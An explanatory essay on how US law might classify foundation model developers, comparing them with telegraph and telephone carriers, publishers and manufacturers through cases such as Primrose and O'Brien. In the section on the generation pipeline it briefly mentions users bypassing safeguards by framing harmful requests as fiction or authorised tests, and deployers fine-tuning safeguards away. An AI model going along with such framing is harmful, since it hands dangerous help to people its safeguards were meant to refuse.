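# Foundation model developers as conduits, publishers or manufacturers

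## What are the three legal classes, and what does a foundation model developer do?

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that its developer trains on a very large and varied body of data. The same model can draft a letter, write software or hold a conversation. The best-known foundation model developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. When a model's output hurts someone, a court has to decide what sort of business the developer is in, because American law applies different rules to companies that carry other people's messages (conduits), companies that publish statements (publishers) and companies that make goods (manufacturers). Courts and legislatures worked out these rules for other industries, and American judges have only recently started on the first large batch of lawsuits over foundation models.

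### The legal classes

A conduit transmits what other people supply and neither chooses nor alters it. The standard example is a telephone company, which connects calls but doesn't control what the callers say. Congress wrote a narrow version of this idea into copyright law. Under that version, as quoted by the legal reference site Digital Law Online, a mere conduit moves material the user chooses between points the user picks, "without modification to the content". A company that wants this protection must prove every element of the rule. One element, listed in the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Limitation on Liability for Transitory Digital Network Communications*, is that the company kept the material no longer than reasonably necessary to transmit it.

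A telephone company is also a common carrier, so it must serve everyone on reasonable terms. Under the Communications Act of 1934, as printed in the U.S. Code (2011), a carrier must provide service "upon reasonable request", publish its charges and avoid unreasonable discrimination between customers. A carrier that knowingly breaches the ban on discrimination must pay $6,000 per offence and $300 for each day the offence continues. "Neutrality" usually refers to the ban on discriminating among lawful customers or messages. The same company is often both a conduit and a common carrier, but the first term describes what it does with messages and the second describes whom it must serve. New York's highest court excused an e-mail service from libel claims in 1999 even though no law required that service to carry everything.

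A publisher, such as a newspaper, communicates a statement as its own or adopts someone else's, and is legally responsible for it as its author would be. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the American law of civil wrongs that courts often follow, anyone who repeats a defamatory statement (a false one that damages a person's reputation) is liable as if they had originally published it (reprinted in Yale Law Tech, 2021). A newspaper can therefore be sued for libel over a reader's letter that it prints.

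A bookshop is a distributor. It passes on other people's statements and is liable only if it knows or has reason to know that a particular book is defamatory. "Reason to know" means having information from which a person of reasonable intelligence would draw that conclusion. The owner isn't expected to read every book, but risks liability by keeping one on the shelf after a customer points out a libel in it. The California Supreme Court took the same position in a 2006 opinion reproduced on FindLaw, which says that vendors and booksellers are liable only after notice, while the original publisher may be liable without it.

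The Volokh Conspiracy blog post *47 U.S.C. § 230 and the Publisher/Distributor/Platform Distinction* explains these levels of liability by freedom to choose. Newspapers chose what to print and were fully liable, while telephone companies could not choose "and therefore were immune". Section 230, the 1996 statute that bars courts from treating online services as publishers of what someone else provided, broke that link by giving immunity to companies that do choose.

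Manufacturers are outside the ladder because their liability concerns things, not statements. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open casebook, sets out the two main texts. The 1965 rule, which the vast majority of states adopted, makes the seller of an unreasonably dangerous defective product liable for physical harm even if it took "all possible care". The 1998 restatement divides defects into three kinds. If one toaster leaves the factory with a loose wire that isn't in the blueprint, it has a manufacturing defect. If the blueprint omits a cheap cut-off switch that would have prevented fires, every toaster has a design defect. A toaster may also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a foreseeable danger.

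What a plaintiff has to prove depends on the kind of defect she alleges. In 2007 the Texas Supreme Court threw out a $215,380 verdict against Ford over a pickup truck whose rear axle had come loose. The trial judge had not asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications, so the jurors might have blamed the design, and a design defect claim requires proof of a safer alternative.

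### Liability in plain words

Suppose the same toaster sets a kitchen on fire. Under negligence, the owner must show that the maker failed to take reasonable care, for example by skipping a test that any sensible manufacturer would have run. Under strict liability, the owner does not have to show carelessness, only that the toaster was defective and that the defect caused the fire. A limit on liability allows the claim but caps the award, perhaps at the price of the toaster. Immunity bars the claim, no matter how careless the maker was or how bad the fire.

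Negligence and strict liability are hard to separate in practice. Under the 1998 test, a design defect depends on foreseeable risks and a reasonable alternative design, which is close to judging whether the maker was careful. Only manufacturing defects carry fully strict liability.

Negligence is also the default. According to the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, and no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. But negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so a person who suffers only financial or emotional harm from a chatbot may have no claim.

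The table puts the classes side by side, following The Volokh Conspiracy for the companies that handle speech and CALI for the manufacturer.

| Class | Control over content | Duty to serve | Standard of liability | What the injured person must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduit (telephone company) | None | Yes, if it is also a common carrier | Immunity, as a rule, for customers' words | Ordinarily no proof is enough |
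| Distributor (bookshop) | Chooses what to stock, does not write it | None | Liability only with notice | A defamatory statement, and that the shop knew or had reason to know of it |
| Publisher (newspaper) | Chooses and can edit everything | None | At least negligence; in some cases knowledge that the statement was false | A false and defamatory statement about the plaintiff, unprivileged publication to others, and fault |
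| Manufacturer (toaster maker) | Designs the whole product | None | Strict for manufacturing defects; a test of reasonableness for design and warnings | A defect present at sale that caused injury or property damage; for design, also a reasonable alternative |

### From raw data to a reply

Control over content is a factor throughout the table, so it matters who controls what when a model produces a reply. This varies between stages of the process.

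The developer begins by gathering data. Its staff choose the sources and set the filtering rules; OpenAI, for example, reduced the share of erotic material in the data for its GPT-4 model. But they cannot check every item. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, cited an estimate that a model the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, does best with about 1.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. They also noted that one widely used collection included a website that encouraged self-harm. Today's mixtures are broader still. Anthropic (2026), in its summary of the training data for Claude Opus 5, describes many datasets with different cut-off dates, some running to July 2026, in languages from English and Chinese to Basque and Breton. A developer can foresee that harmful text will get in, but not which passage will matter.

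Pretraining comes next. Engineers choose the architecture, the overall plan of the model's calculations. The weights, the numbers that fill in the plan, start out more or less random. A learning algorithm feeds in the opening of a sentence, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction a little closer. After a vast number of repetitions, the model predicts plausible text. In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, but here no one picks the individual weights, and even the people who trained the model largely can't interpret them.

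A model at this stage rarely declines to respond. If someone asks it what a named person was accused of, the most likely continuation is an accusation, and the model supplies one whether or not it is true. An early version of ChatGPT produced the false claim that Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the link came from his academic articles on the subject.

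The developer has much more control over the training that follows. In supervised fine-tuning, people, and increasingly other AI models, write examples of good answers, and the developer trains the model on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer builds a second model that scores replies the way human raters would, then trains the first model to score well. In a newer method, the developer rewards the model for correct answers on tasks where a program can check them, mostly in mathematics and coding. Ramakrishnan credits this method with most of the recent gains in those fields.

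Alignment is the part of this training that shapes what a model is disposed to do. Some developers publish the behavior they are aiming for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, combined fixed rules with defaults that users and other businesses could override. A developer knows what it rewarded, but it is much harder to know how that training will carry over to situations no trainer imagined. Training a model to follow instructions well can also make it follow harmful instructions more readily.

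After training, someone writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. The developer writes the prompt for its own app. If a bank builds the model into its help chat, the bank is the deployer and can write its own prompt, and the customer who types a question is the user. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. In this ranking, "platform" means OpenAI and "developer" means the deployer. The foundation model developer sets the outer limits, and the deployer customises the model within them, often for a product that the foundation model developer has never seen.

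Filters and other checks then operate while people are using the model. These are output control, which is separate from alignment because it leaves the model's dispositions unchanged. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. For the previous pair, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and extended the finding to Fable 5 because both were the same underlying model. Their outputs still differed, because some questions put to Fable 5 went to an older and less capable model instead.

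Developers have less control over the user's prompt than over any other input. Users may ask innocent questions with awkward answers, or may try to bypass the safeguards by presenting a harmful request as fiction or as an authorised test. Developers expect this and hire testers to try it first, but the UK government's AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

Finally, the system generates the reply. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one, partly by chance, and the process repeats until the text is complete. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies. The text is mostly new, and nobody at the company wrote it. Henderson and colleagues point out that it can be harmful even when no single harmful document in the training data is the source.

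### Forms of release

How much control the developer keeps after launch depends on how it releases the model. With an app such as ChatGPT, the developer runs the model on its own systems, writes the system prompt and can change the model, add a filter or close an account at any time. With a paid programming interface (API), deployers send requests from their own software and may be able to fine-tune a private copy. They can use fine-tuning to remove safeguards, but the developer keeps the weights and can monitor for this and cut off access.

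A developer that releases a model with open weights posts the weights online, where anyone can download, copy and alter them. A person with modest technical skill can train the safeguards away, and the developer cannot monitor the copies or recall them if it discovers a flaw. But outside researchers can examine the weights directly, which much work on how models function requires. Some developers take an intermediate approach, giving the full model to vetted organisations first and a restricted one to everybody else.

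Developers decide whom to serve and for what, whichever form they choose. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the binding rules that 30 developers imposed on users and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69, OpenAI's had 46, and that of Reka, a start-up, had 15. Nine of the 30 developers restricted political content, eight restricted medical advice, and some used their terms to keep out competitors. A telephone company that cut off callers for discussing politics would breach its duties as a carrier, but developers currently owe the public no such duty.

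A developer therefore picks the data, trains the model's dispositions, sets the outer limits on instructions and, unless it has released the weights, filters the outputs. Automated systems scan the traffic for signs of misuse, and staff may review some of what is flagged. But with hundreds of millions of users, almost every reply reaches its reader before anyone at the company has seen it. The developer shapes every output but reads almost none, so it is unclear which row of the table describes it.

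## How did telegraph companies come to serve everyone while limiting their liability for errors?

Telegraph operators handled every word their customers sent but had no say in what those words were. In the United States, state legislatures decided whom telegraph companies had to serve. The companies limited their own liability for errors through terms on the back of the message form, and most courts accepted those terms.

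### The duty to serve

Samuel Morse's business partners first tried to sell his telegraph patent to the federal government, and when that failed they used it to fend off competitors. John argues in *The New York Telegraph Act of 1848 and the Culture of Entrepreneurship* that the act created a new political environment, in which a second generation of promoters followed a very different strategy. History of Computer Communications describes the act, passed in April 1848, as a general incorporation law. Such laws let promoters form a company without asking the legislature for an individual charter.

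In 1873 the New York Court of Common Pleas heard a case in which a telegraph company denied that it had to transmit the plaintiffs' dispatches. As the court described the state's telegraph statute, every telegraph company in New York had to accept dispatches from individuals and other lines, on payment of its usual charges, and transmit them "with impartiality and good faith". But a company could refuse dispatches from a line that ran parallel to its own or competed with it.

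An 1890 version of New York's law required telegraph and telephone companies to send messages in the order they received them and let a sender sue for $100 if they didn't. The rule is still on the books, as the New York State Senate's *Transmission of dispatches* shows. Indiana had a similar statute with the same penalty, and Georgia set a $100 penalty for failing to transmit with due diligence. None of these laws fixed the price of a telegram. In New York the "usual charges" were whatever the company's own rules set, so a company had to treat customers alike but could choose its rates.

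Legislators had good reason to worry about favouritism. Traders bought and sold by wire, and a company that sent one trader's order ahead of another's could decide who got the better price. Competition offered little protection, since Western Union controlled more than ninety percent of its field by 1866, according to Blondheim (2004). Blondheim's paper, *Rehearsal for Media Regulation*, traces a debate in Congress over the telegraph and the news that lasted from 1866 to 1900.

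Western Union also had a close ally in the Associated Press, the wire service that supplied most newspapers with their telegraphic news. According to Revolutions in Communication's *Three monopolies that built the telegraph*, Western Union gave the Associated Press far lower rates than any competitor could hope for, and the Associated Press kept criticism of Western Union out of the papers. Under the deal, member newspapers used Western Union's wires and would not back a new telegraph company, according to Techdirt's *The Telegraph And Natural Monopolies In Communications*. Contemporaries called the pair "a double-headed monopoly". Although only a small minority of Americans sent telegrams, the Associated Press reached nearly everyone who could read a newspaper.

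The impartiality statutes probably did little about this alliance. New York, Indiana and Michigan all let telegraph companies arrange with newspapers to send news of general interest out of turn. The exception was sensible, since news goes stale, but it left a gap in the duty where the Associated Press operated, and Congress did not close it. Wolff, in *The Telegraph Act of 1866*, concedes that the first federal statute on the subject is easy to dismiss as a weak compromise, but he thinks the debate behind it was a bold response to a monopoly larger than any the country had seen.

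### One dot in a wool merchant's telegram

Customers wrote their messages on forms that carried a notice limiting what the company would pay for mistakes, delays and non-delivery. The leading case on the notice is *Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1894.

In June 1887 Frank Primrose, a wool dealer in Philadelphia, sent an agent, William Toland, to Kansas and Colorado with instructions to buy 50,000 pounds of wool and then wait for orders. On June 16 he paid $1.15 to send Toland a telegram in a private code. Part of it read "busy bay all kinds quo". In the code "bay" meant "I have bought" and "quo" meant five hundred thousand pounds, so Primrose was reporting a purchase of his own. Toland's copy had "buy" instead of "bay". Toland took this as an order and bought about 300,000 pounds. Primrose lost more than $20,000 in settling with the sellers.

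In the Morse code of the day, "a" was a dot and a dash, and "u" was two dots and a dash. The message was still correct when an operator wrote it down at Brookville, a relay station in Kansas, but wrong when his colleague wrote it down at Ellis, the next stop. The evidence did not show whether someone had misread a colleague's handwriting, tapped an extra dot or misheard one.

Western Union relied on the terms on the back of its message form, which limited its liability for an ordinary message to the price of sending it, even if its staff had been negligent. For an extra half of that price, a customer could have the message "repeated", meaning that the receiving office would telegraph it back to the originating office for comparison. This raised the limit to fifty times the sum received for sending the message. A customer who wanted more cover could insure a message for a stated amount. The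 terms also excluded liability for errors "in cipher or obscure messages". Primrose testified that he did not remember ever reading the terms, although he kept a book of the forms in his office and each had an instruction on the front to read the back.

The trial judge held that Primrose could recover $1.15 at most. He wasn't claiming that amount, so he got nothing. The Supreme Court affirmed, with two justices dissenting.

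### Why the Court said telegraph companies "are not common carriers"

Justice Gray's opinion separated two obligations that usually went together. A railroad had to accept everyone's goods, and it was liable for almost any loss, even if it had not been careless, except losses caused by acts of God or public enemies. Gray held that telegraph companies had the first obligation, to serve all customers alike "without discrimination", but not the second. When he wrote that "they are not common carriers", he meant that they did not insure their messages. In today's usage they would be common carriers, because they had to serve everyone.

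He reasoned from the nature of the business. A carrier holds the goods and could steal them or collude with thieves, which was why the old rule was so harsh. It can also ask what the goods are worth and charge accordingly. A telegraph company holds only a message with no value of its own, and has to translate it into different symbols, a process "peculiarly liable to mistakes". Only the sender knows what depends on the message, and often he can't reveal that without spoiling his plans. So a telegraph company was liable only for carelessness.

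Gray said that a telegraph company, like a railroad, could not contract out of all liability for carelessness. But a railroad could agree a cap with its customer. In an earlier case the Court had held the owner of five horses to a limit of $200 each, although one was a racehorse worth $15,000. Gray thought it would be odd to give telegraph companies less freedom to limit their liability than railroads had. Judges who enforced such clauses generally refused to extend them to wilful misconduct or gross negligence, but Gray found no evidence of either in a confusion over one dot.

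He also had a ground that did not depend on the form. Under *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case of 1854, someone who breaks a contract pays for the losses that ordinarily follow, plus any unusual ones that both sides could foresee when they made the contract. Western Union's clerk knew that Primrose dealt in wool, but he could not understand the message. Nobody at the company could have foreseen a $20,000 loss, so the damages would have been $1.15 even without the clause. *Primrose* is therefore weaker authority for the clause than it looks.

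### What half the price again bought

Suppose that Primrose had sent the same message in plain English, so that the exclusion for cipher did not apply, and had $20,000 at stake. Kansas was more than 1,000 miles away, so under the form he could have insured the full amount for two percent, or $400, plus the price of a repeated message.

| Service | Price | Check for accuracy | Most the company would pay for a careless error |
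|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message | $1.15 | None | $1.15 |
| Repeated message | $1.73 | Sent back and compared | $57.50, or $86.25 if the surcharge counts |
| Repeated and insured for $20,000 | $401.73 | Sent back and compared | $20,000 |

Repeating a message therefore did little for a customer who wanted compensation, since the company's liability was still capped at fifty times a small fee. Its main value was in catching mistakes. The offices at Brookville and Ellis had kept differing copies of Primrose's telegram, and Gray concluded that comparing them would have exposed the error. For a customer using a code, this check was arguably the only benefit of paying for repetition, because the form disclaimed liability for errors in cipher messages in every case.

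The extra charge for Primrose's message, about 58 cents, would have been worth paying to protect against a $20,000 loss if the chance of such an error was greater than about one in 35,000. For a message with only $5 at stake, the chance would have to be above 11 percent, and few people would bother. Kentucky's highest court had made the same point in the earliest American case on the clause. It reasoned that the sender knows how much the message matters and can either send it cheaply at his own risk or pay for the company to share the risk, so the rule "only fixes the price of that responsibility".

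This works only if customers know about the choice. It also assumes that the cheap rate was lower than what Western Union would have charged if it had borne the risk on every telegram. Gray did not examine what that price would have been.

### The courts that refused

Gray counted four states, Illinois, Maine, Ohio and Kansas, where courts had struck down the repeated-message clause without relying on a statute. A federal judge, Justice Woods, had told a jury much the same.

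The Illinois case began when a customer's order to sell 100 shares of Western Union reached the broker as an order to sell 1,000. The Illinois judges called the clause "unjust, unconscionable, without consideration, and utterly void". They reasoned that the law already obliged the company to transmit messages correctly and that the customer had already paid for this, so a promise to take care only if he paid 50% more gave him nothing new. He also had no choice about the basic charge, "no matter how exorbitant it might be". Maine's judges asked why a company with "entire control" of its staff and instruments should need a special fee to guard against its own negligence.

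Gray answered that the Illinois court had misread the price list. The basic rate, he said, was the price of a message sent at the customer's risk, and a guarantee cost extra. This is a fair reply if the company may decide what its basic service includes, but the Illinois judges denied that it could. They thought that a business with a public duty could not make careful work an optional extra. Since one company controlled most of the wires, their worry about the customer's lack of choice seems reasonable, and Gray did not really engage with it.

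Primrose's lawyer had also pointed out that a customer could prove a message had changed on the way, but the evidence of how it changed was in the company's offices. Exceptions for gross negligence do little for a customer who can't find out what happened. Illinois dealt with this by presuming carelessness unless the company explained the error.

Some other decisions against the companies were narrower. Courts in Pennsylvania and Louisiana sided with recipients of garbled telegrams, who could not have agreed in advance to a form they had never seen. Maine and Wisconsin refused to enforce limits on cheap night messages, where the form left out the option to have the message repeated and capped liability at the price paid. Gray could accept the night-message cases, because his reasoning depended on the customer being able to choose a safer service.

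### From private contract to public tariff

Michigan's Supreme Court had found such limits reasonable, but the state legislature then passed a statute making companies pay for the full damage their negligence caused. The statute, *Act 195 of 1893*, covers "any repeated or non-repeated message", so liability no longer depended on whether the sender had chosen to have the message repeated.

Western Union challenged the Michigan statute before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Commercial Milling Company* (1910). In August 1904 a Detroit milling company received an offer of 10,000 bushels of wheat at $1.01 a bushel, open for immediate acceptance, and wired its acceptance to Kansas City. The telegram reached the relay station in Chicago within a minute or two, and no one showed what became of it after that. A jury awarded the millers $960. Western Union argued that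 the statute interfered with interstate commerce and with its freedom of contract.

The Supreme Court ruled against Western Union. Ballotpedia's *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Commercial Milling Company* lists the vote as six to one, with Holmes dissenting. The majority held that a state could forbid a public service company to limit its liability for its own negligence, and that Michigan had only enforced a duty the company already had. So in 1910 the clause was valid in some states and void in others, depending on local policy.

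By then Congress had already changed the law for later messages. In June 1910 the Mann-Elkins Act brought telegraph, telephone and cable companies under the railroad statute that the Interstate Commerce Commission administered. The act allowed companies to charge different rates for different classes of message, and it listed "repeated" and "unrepeated" messages among those classes.

State courts disagreed about whether the act displaced their own rules. Mississippi's Supreme Court first decided that the act had displaced its ban on the clause, and then reversed itself. In *Postal Telegraph-Cable Company v. Warren-Godwin Lumber Company* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Mississippi could not refuse to enforce the clause for interstate messages. Chief Justice White reasoned that Congress had wanted equal and uniform rates, which would be impossible if each state decided whether the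 limit applied. He added that the power to set a rate for unrepeated messages included the power to attach a reasonable limit on liability.

Some customers had never agreed to the limit on liability. In September 1917 the Barcelona office of Esteve Brothers, a firm of cotton traders, cabled its New Orleans office to sell 200 bales. The message arrived as an order for 2,000, and the firm lost $31,095. Western Union's share of the charge was $4.65. The Barcelona office had not used a Western Union form and did not know about the limit, so Esteve had a serious argument, under the reasoning in *Primrose*, that no contract covered the loss. The trial judge and the appeal court both awarded Esteve the full amount.

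In *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Esteve Brothers & Company* (1921), the U.S. Supreme Court cut the damages to $4.65. Justice Brandeis explained that since 1910 the liability limit had been part of the lawful rate, like the price. A company that had to treat customers equally could not charge two of them the same price and give one better cover against mistakes. The limit therefore applied whether or not a customer agreed to it, "because when the rate is used, dissent is without effect". A customer who thought the limit unreasonable could complain to the Interstate Commerce Commission, but it bound everybody until the Commission set it aside.

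Legislatures had required telegraph companies to treat customers equally in order to protect them, but after *Esteve* the same principle stopped a company from paying a customer harmed by its error more than the liability limit. Writers still dispute whether anyone intended the limit to be given in exchange for the duty to serve, but the Court had now tied the two together in law.

Repeating a cable to check it cost an extra quarter of the basic charge and raised the cap on Western Union's liability to fifty times that extra sum, which would have been about $58 for Esteve. Brandeis said that this higher limit might be void if a customer who had paid for repetition challenged it, but he did not need to decide because Esteve had not paid. Cover for domestic telegrams had become much cheaper by then. A sender could declare a value and pay a tenth of one percent of it. On a $20,000 message that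 would be $20, where Primrose would have paid $400.

The Communications Act of 1934 replaced the Interstate Commerce Commission with the Federal Communications Commission as the regulator of telephone companies. The act banned unreasonable discrimination, and Brandeis had derived the binding limit from the same kind of rule. Reid (2024) warns in *Uncommon Carriage* against reading these statutes as stages in the development of a single law of common carriage. He sees them as separate schemes for separate industries, each shaped by the technology and politics of its time. The telegraph cases support him to some extent, since Gray's whole argument for limited liability rested on features of telegraphy, such as the translation of messages into dots and dashes.

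### Who gained and who lost

Western Union gained the most from these limits. Its liability for an ordinary message was capped at the price of that message, and after 1919 no state could raise the cap for interstate messages. Businesses that sent large orders by wire could protect themselves if they knew the rules. People sending trivial messages may have gained through lower prices, but neither Gray nor Brandeis looked for evidence that they had.

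Limited liability hurt customers like Primrose and Esteve, who each saved less than two dollars by not paying for repetition and lost tens of thousands. It also hurt families whose losses had no market price. In February 1887 William Reese's wife was dying, and he wired the news to his brother-in-law in Crawfordsville, Indiana, fifteen miles away. The telegram took more than twenty days to arrive, and by then she was dead. Repetition would have been little use to someone in Reese's position, because it catches wrong words but doesn't speed up delivery once a telegram has reached the right office.

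Indiana's Supreme Court held that Western Union could be liable for Reese's anguish because it had failed in its duty "as a servant of the public", although the common law ordinarily awarded nothing for mental suffering alone. *Telegraph Torts*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, found over 800 cases of this kind between 1881 and 1944. By 1924 eleven states allowed such claims and fourteen, now including Indiana, did not. The judges who allowed them, mostly in rural states, argued that the public duty required a higher standard of care, whereas Gray had treated the two separately. From 1940 onward, several courts held that federal law had displaced state claims over interstate telegrams, including claims like Reese's.

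## When did a telegraph or telephone company answer for what its customers said?

The liability limits that Western Union defended in *Primrose* and *Esteve* covered its own mistakes. A telegram delivered without error could still do harm if the sender had written something defamatory. The victim had not signed the message form, so the company could not rely on the terms on the back. Its staff had also read the words, since an operator had to read a message to send it.

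In libel law, "publication" means communicating a defamatory statement to anyone other than the person it is about. A telegraph operator who wired a defamatory message to a colleague in another town had arguably published it. American courts gave telegraph companies a privilege, a defence that protects someone who passes on a defamatory statement for a good reason and fails if that person abuses it. The courts therefore treated the companies differently from newspapers without making them immune.

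### "Slippery Sam"

In January 1893 Western Union's operator at New Ulm, Minnesota, accepted a telegram for S. D. Peterson, a state senator then at the legislature in St. Paul. It read "Slippery Sam, your name is pants" and was signed only "Many Republicans". Peterson sued the company for libel, and a jury awarded him $5,200.

The Minnesota Supreme Court decided the appeal, *Peterson v. Western Union Telegraph Co*, in 1896. The judges agreed that "slippery" could mean dishonest, and held that Western Union had technically published the telegram by sending it to its own operator in St. Paul. A common carrier had to accept all proper messages, but not libellous ones. If a message looked innocent and the operator sent it in good faith, the company was not liable even if the message proved libellous, because an operator "must decide promptly" and cannot wait for a lawyer. The company lost this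 protection if the message was clearly open to a libellous meaning, no responsible person had signed it, nobody had reason to think it was in code, and the operator had been careless or had acted in bad faith. The judges left the question of carelessness or bad faith to the jury.

They also called the $5,200 award "simply farcical". In Western Union's favor, the libel had reached one new reader, the St. Paul operator, for whom repeating it would have been a crime. The case went through four trials. In 1898 the Minnesota Supreme Court threw out another verdict because the trial judge had let jurors punish the company for keeping a bad operator or for having no rule against libellous messages. The company's liability depended only on whether the operator's own act was wrongful. In 1899 the court gave Peterson a choice between a fifth trial and $1,000, half of what the last jury had awarded.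 It held Western Union responsible for the operator's bad faith because his job required him to examine messages and send them on.

### How much a clerk had to notice

The Minnesota test left open how closely a clerk had to read a message. Judge Lochren addressed this in *Nye v. Western Union Tel. Co.* (1900), in the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Minnesota. A man in New York had sent two telegrams to Minneapolis saying that Frank Nye, a lawyer there, had sold his political support in 1896. One went to an associate of Nye's and the other to Nye himself. Lochren told the jury that Nye could not recover for the first, because a clerk might have taken its phrase "bought off" to refer to a property deal. The jury awarded $500 for the second.

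Lochren then set that verdict aside. He accepted that a telegraph company had both a right and a duty to refuse a message that was obscene, profane or "clearly libelous" on its face and plainly meant only to defame, just as a passenger carrier could turn away someone with a contagious disease. But a receiving clerk scans a message only to check that it is legible and to work out the charge, and has no duty to censor it and no right to question the sender. So the company was liable only if a person of ordinary intelligence, knowing nothing about the people involved, would necessarily conclude that the purpose was defamation. A clerk who thought about Nye's telegram at all would probably have guessed that Nye had asked what people were saying about him.

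Lochren also feared that under a stricter rule senders and recipients would conspire to extract money from a rich company. An episode in Mississippi the following year shows why he might have worried, although no one alleged a conspiracy. A former senator wired a Vicksburg newspaper editor to call his article a lie, adding "You nasty dog". The editor printed the telegram in his own paper, sued Western Union and won $5,000 from a jury. In *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Cashman* (1906), the Fifth Circuit judge reviewing the case called the company "the only innocent party in the matter".

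The fullest defence of the privilege came in a case about a much longer telegram. In September 1936 an unidentified person handed a Western Union branch in Boston a 1,461-word message for Father Charles Coughlin in Royal Oak, Michigan. It attacked Thomas O'Brien, whom Coughlin had advised to run for the Senate and the vice-presidency. Operators sent it to Detroit within an hour. The message was obviously defamatory, and O'Brien argued that the privilege could not cover it.

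In *O'Brien v. Western Union Telegraph Co.* (1940), the First Circuit rejected O'Brien's argument and upheld the jury's verdict for the company. Judge Magruder started from the rule in the Restatement of Torts. A utility with a duty to transmit messages could send even an obviously defamatory one without liability, unless the staff who handled it knew or had reason to know that the sender had no privilege to send it. Senders often have such a privilege. Someone who reports a suspected thief to the police, for example, may be protected even if the suspicion is wrong.

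Magruder's reasons were mostly practical. Western Union's Boston offices handled 72,626 messages that day, and spending one minute judging each would have taken about 150 people a full eight-hour shift. Those people could not have settled the legal question, because courts disagreed about whether a citizen was privileged to publish damaging claims he honestly believed about a candidate. California's highest court had reversed itself on the point within a few years. Magruder thought it "preposterous" to assume that clerks knew the law of Massachusetts or Michigan on the subject, so the rule concerned only what they knew of the facts. He added that referring doubtful messages to head office would delay them and show the libel to more people than sending it would.

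Magruder concluded that a telegraph company could be liable for routine transmission, if at all, only in the "necessarily rare cases" where the employee knew that the message was spurious or that the sender was acting in bad faith. This was narrower than the Minnesota test, under which an operator's carelessness could make the company liable. He also held that uniform federal rules had replaced state law on this question for interstate telegrams.

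### The cases Western Union lost

The privilege failed a decade later. In October 1946 Thomas Lesesne, an official at South Carolina's State Board of Health, struck and killed a woman while driving in Columbia. A man named Willingham wired Lesesne's superior, Dr. James Hayne, that no Democratic politician was big enough to "fix the death". A coroner's jury later cleared Lesesne, and he sued and won $2,000.

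In *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Lesesne* (1950), the Fourth Circuit repeated the arguments for the privilege, citing the volume of messages, the speed customers expected, the junior staff and the difficulty of the legal questions. But it also thought the wording alone might have given the clerks reason to know that the sender, Willingham, was acting from spite. A jury could decide the question, because the insults and the talk of a political cover-up weighed against privilege, although a citizen may complain to an official about a subordinate. The court ordered a new trial only because jurors had seen abusive telegrams from Willingham that had nothing to do with Lesesne. A company handling so many messages could not be expected to remember what a customer had sent days or weeks before.

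The second jury awarded $1,833.34 for the telegram to Hayne, and the Fourth Circuit upheld the award in *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Lesesne* (1952). Western Union's rules required staff to refuse libellous messages and to ask a superior when in doubt, but nobody had asked. The court said that breaking this rule could not make the company liable for a privileged message, and that no one could draw an unfavourable inference from the rule itself. Western Union could therefore hold its staff to a higher standard than the law required without increasing its liability.

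These were small sums for Western Union. It faced a more serious case over its office in Bridgeton, New Jersey, where customers sent bets on horse races by telegram. When a state detective handed in a bet in June 1948, the clerk reworded it, saying the shorter form was cheaper and the bookmaker would understand it. Racing forms lay around the office, and clerks told customers how to word their bets. The local prosecutor said he then warned the company that this was bookmaking and had to stop, but its representatives remembered a vaguer conversation. In the six months before police raided the office in April 1950, it issued about 8,000 money orders to two bookmakers, for bets worth $103,466.98. The company earned $11,119.51 in charges, about eleven cents per dollar bet.

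A jury convicted Western Union and its manager of keeping a disorderly house, an old common-law crime. The company argued that it had to accept everyone's telegrams, and that it could avoid the crime only by judging the legality of every message, which would be censorship. The New Jersey Supreme Court answered in *State v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1953) that "service without discrimination does not require a telegraph company to abet criminals". The censorship argument was serious in *O'Brien*, where a clerk would have had to guess at facts and law. It was weak in the Bridgeton case, where the messages were plainly bets, the clerks helped to write them, and the company's own lawyer conceded that his clients knew what they were doing.

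### The bishop and the recorded messages

Telephone companies had the same duty to serve as telegraph companies, but their employees did not read or repeat what callers said. New York's courts had to decide whether a telephone company was liable if it learned of a libel anyway.

In January 1969 Donald Jackson, who had a weekly radio programme in Buffalo, began urging people to dial two telephone numbers. Callers heard a recording that accused Leroy Anderson, a bishop in the Church of God in Christ, of fathering several children by girls in his church. New York Telephone had attached the equipment that let callers hear it. The bishop obtained a letter from the county's Department of Social Services saying that it had no record of him as a putative father, and took it to the company's area manager. The manager dialled the number, listened, and said he would try to have the recording stopped.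 Jackson put out four more over the next six weeks. The company's lawyers had advised that it had no right to interfere. A supervisor testified that no one had offered him proof that the recordings were true, "nor did I ask for any". That May, 26 of the 65 churches under Anderson voted to leave his jurisdiction.

The trial judge dismissed Anderson's claims, but the New York Appellate Division revived them by three votes to two in *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co* (1973). The majority reasoned that telegraph companies had their privilege because they had no time to investigate, whereas New York Telephone had weeks. Once the company had heard such serious accusations and a denial, the majority said, it should at least have contacted Jackson, and it could have removed the recording equipment while leaving him his ordinary telephone service. If the inquiry turned up even slight evidence that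 the accusations were true, the company could leave the equipment in place without risk.

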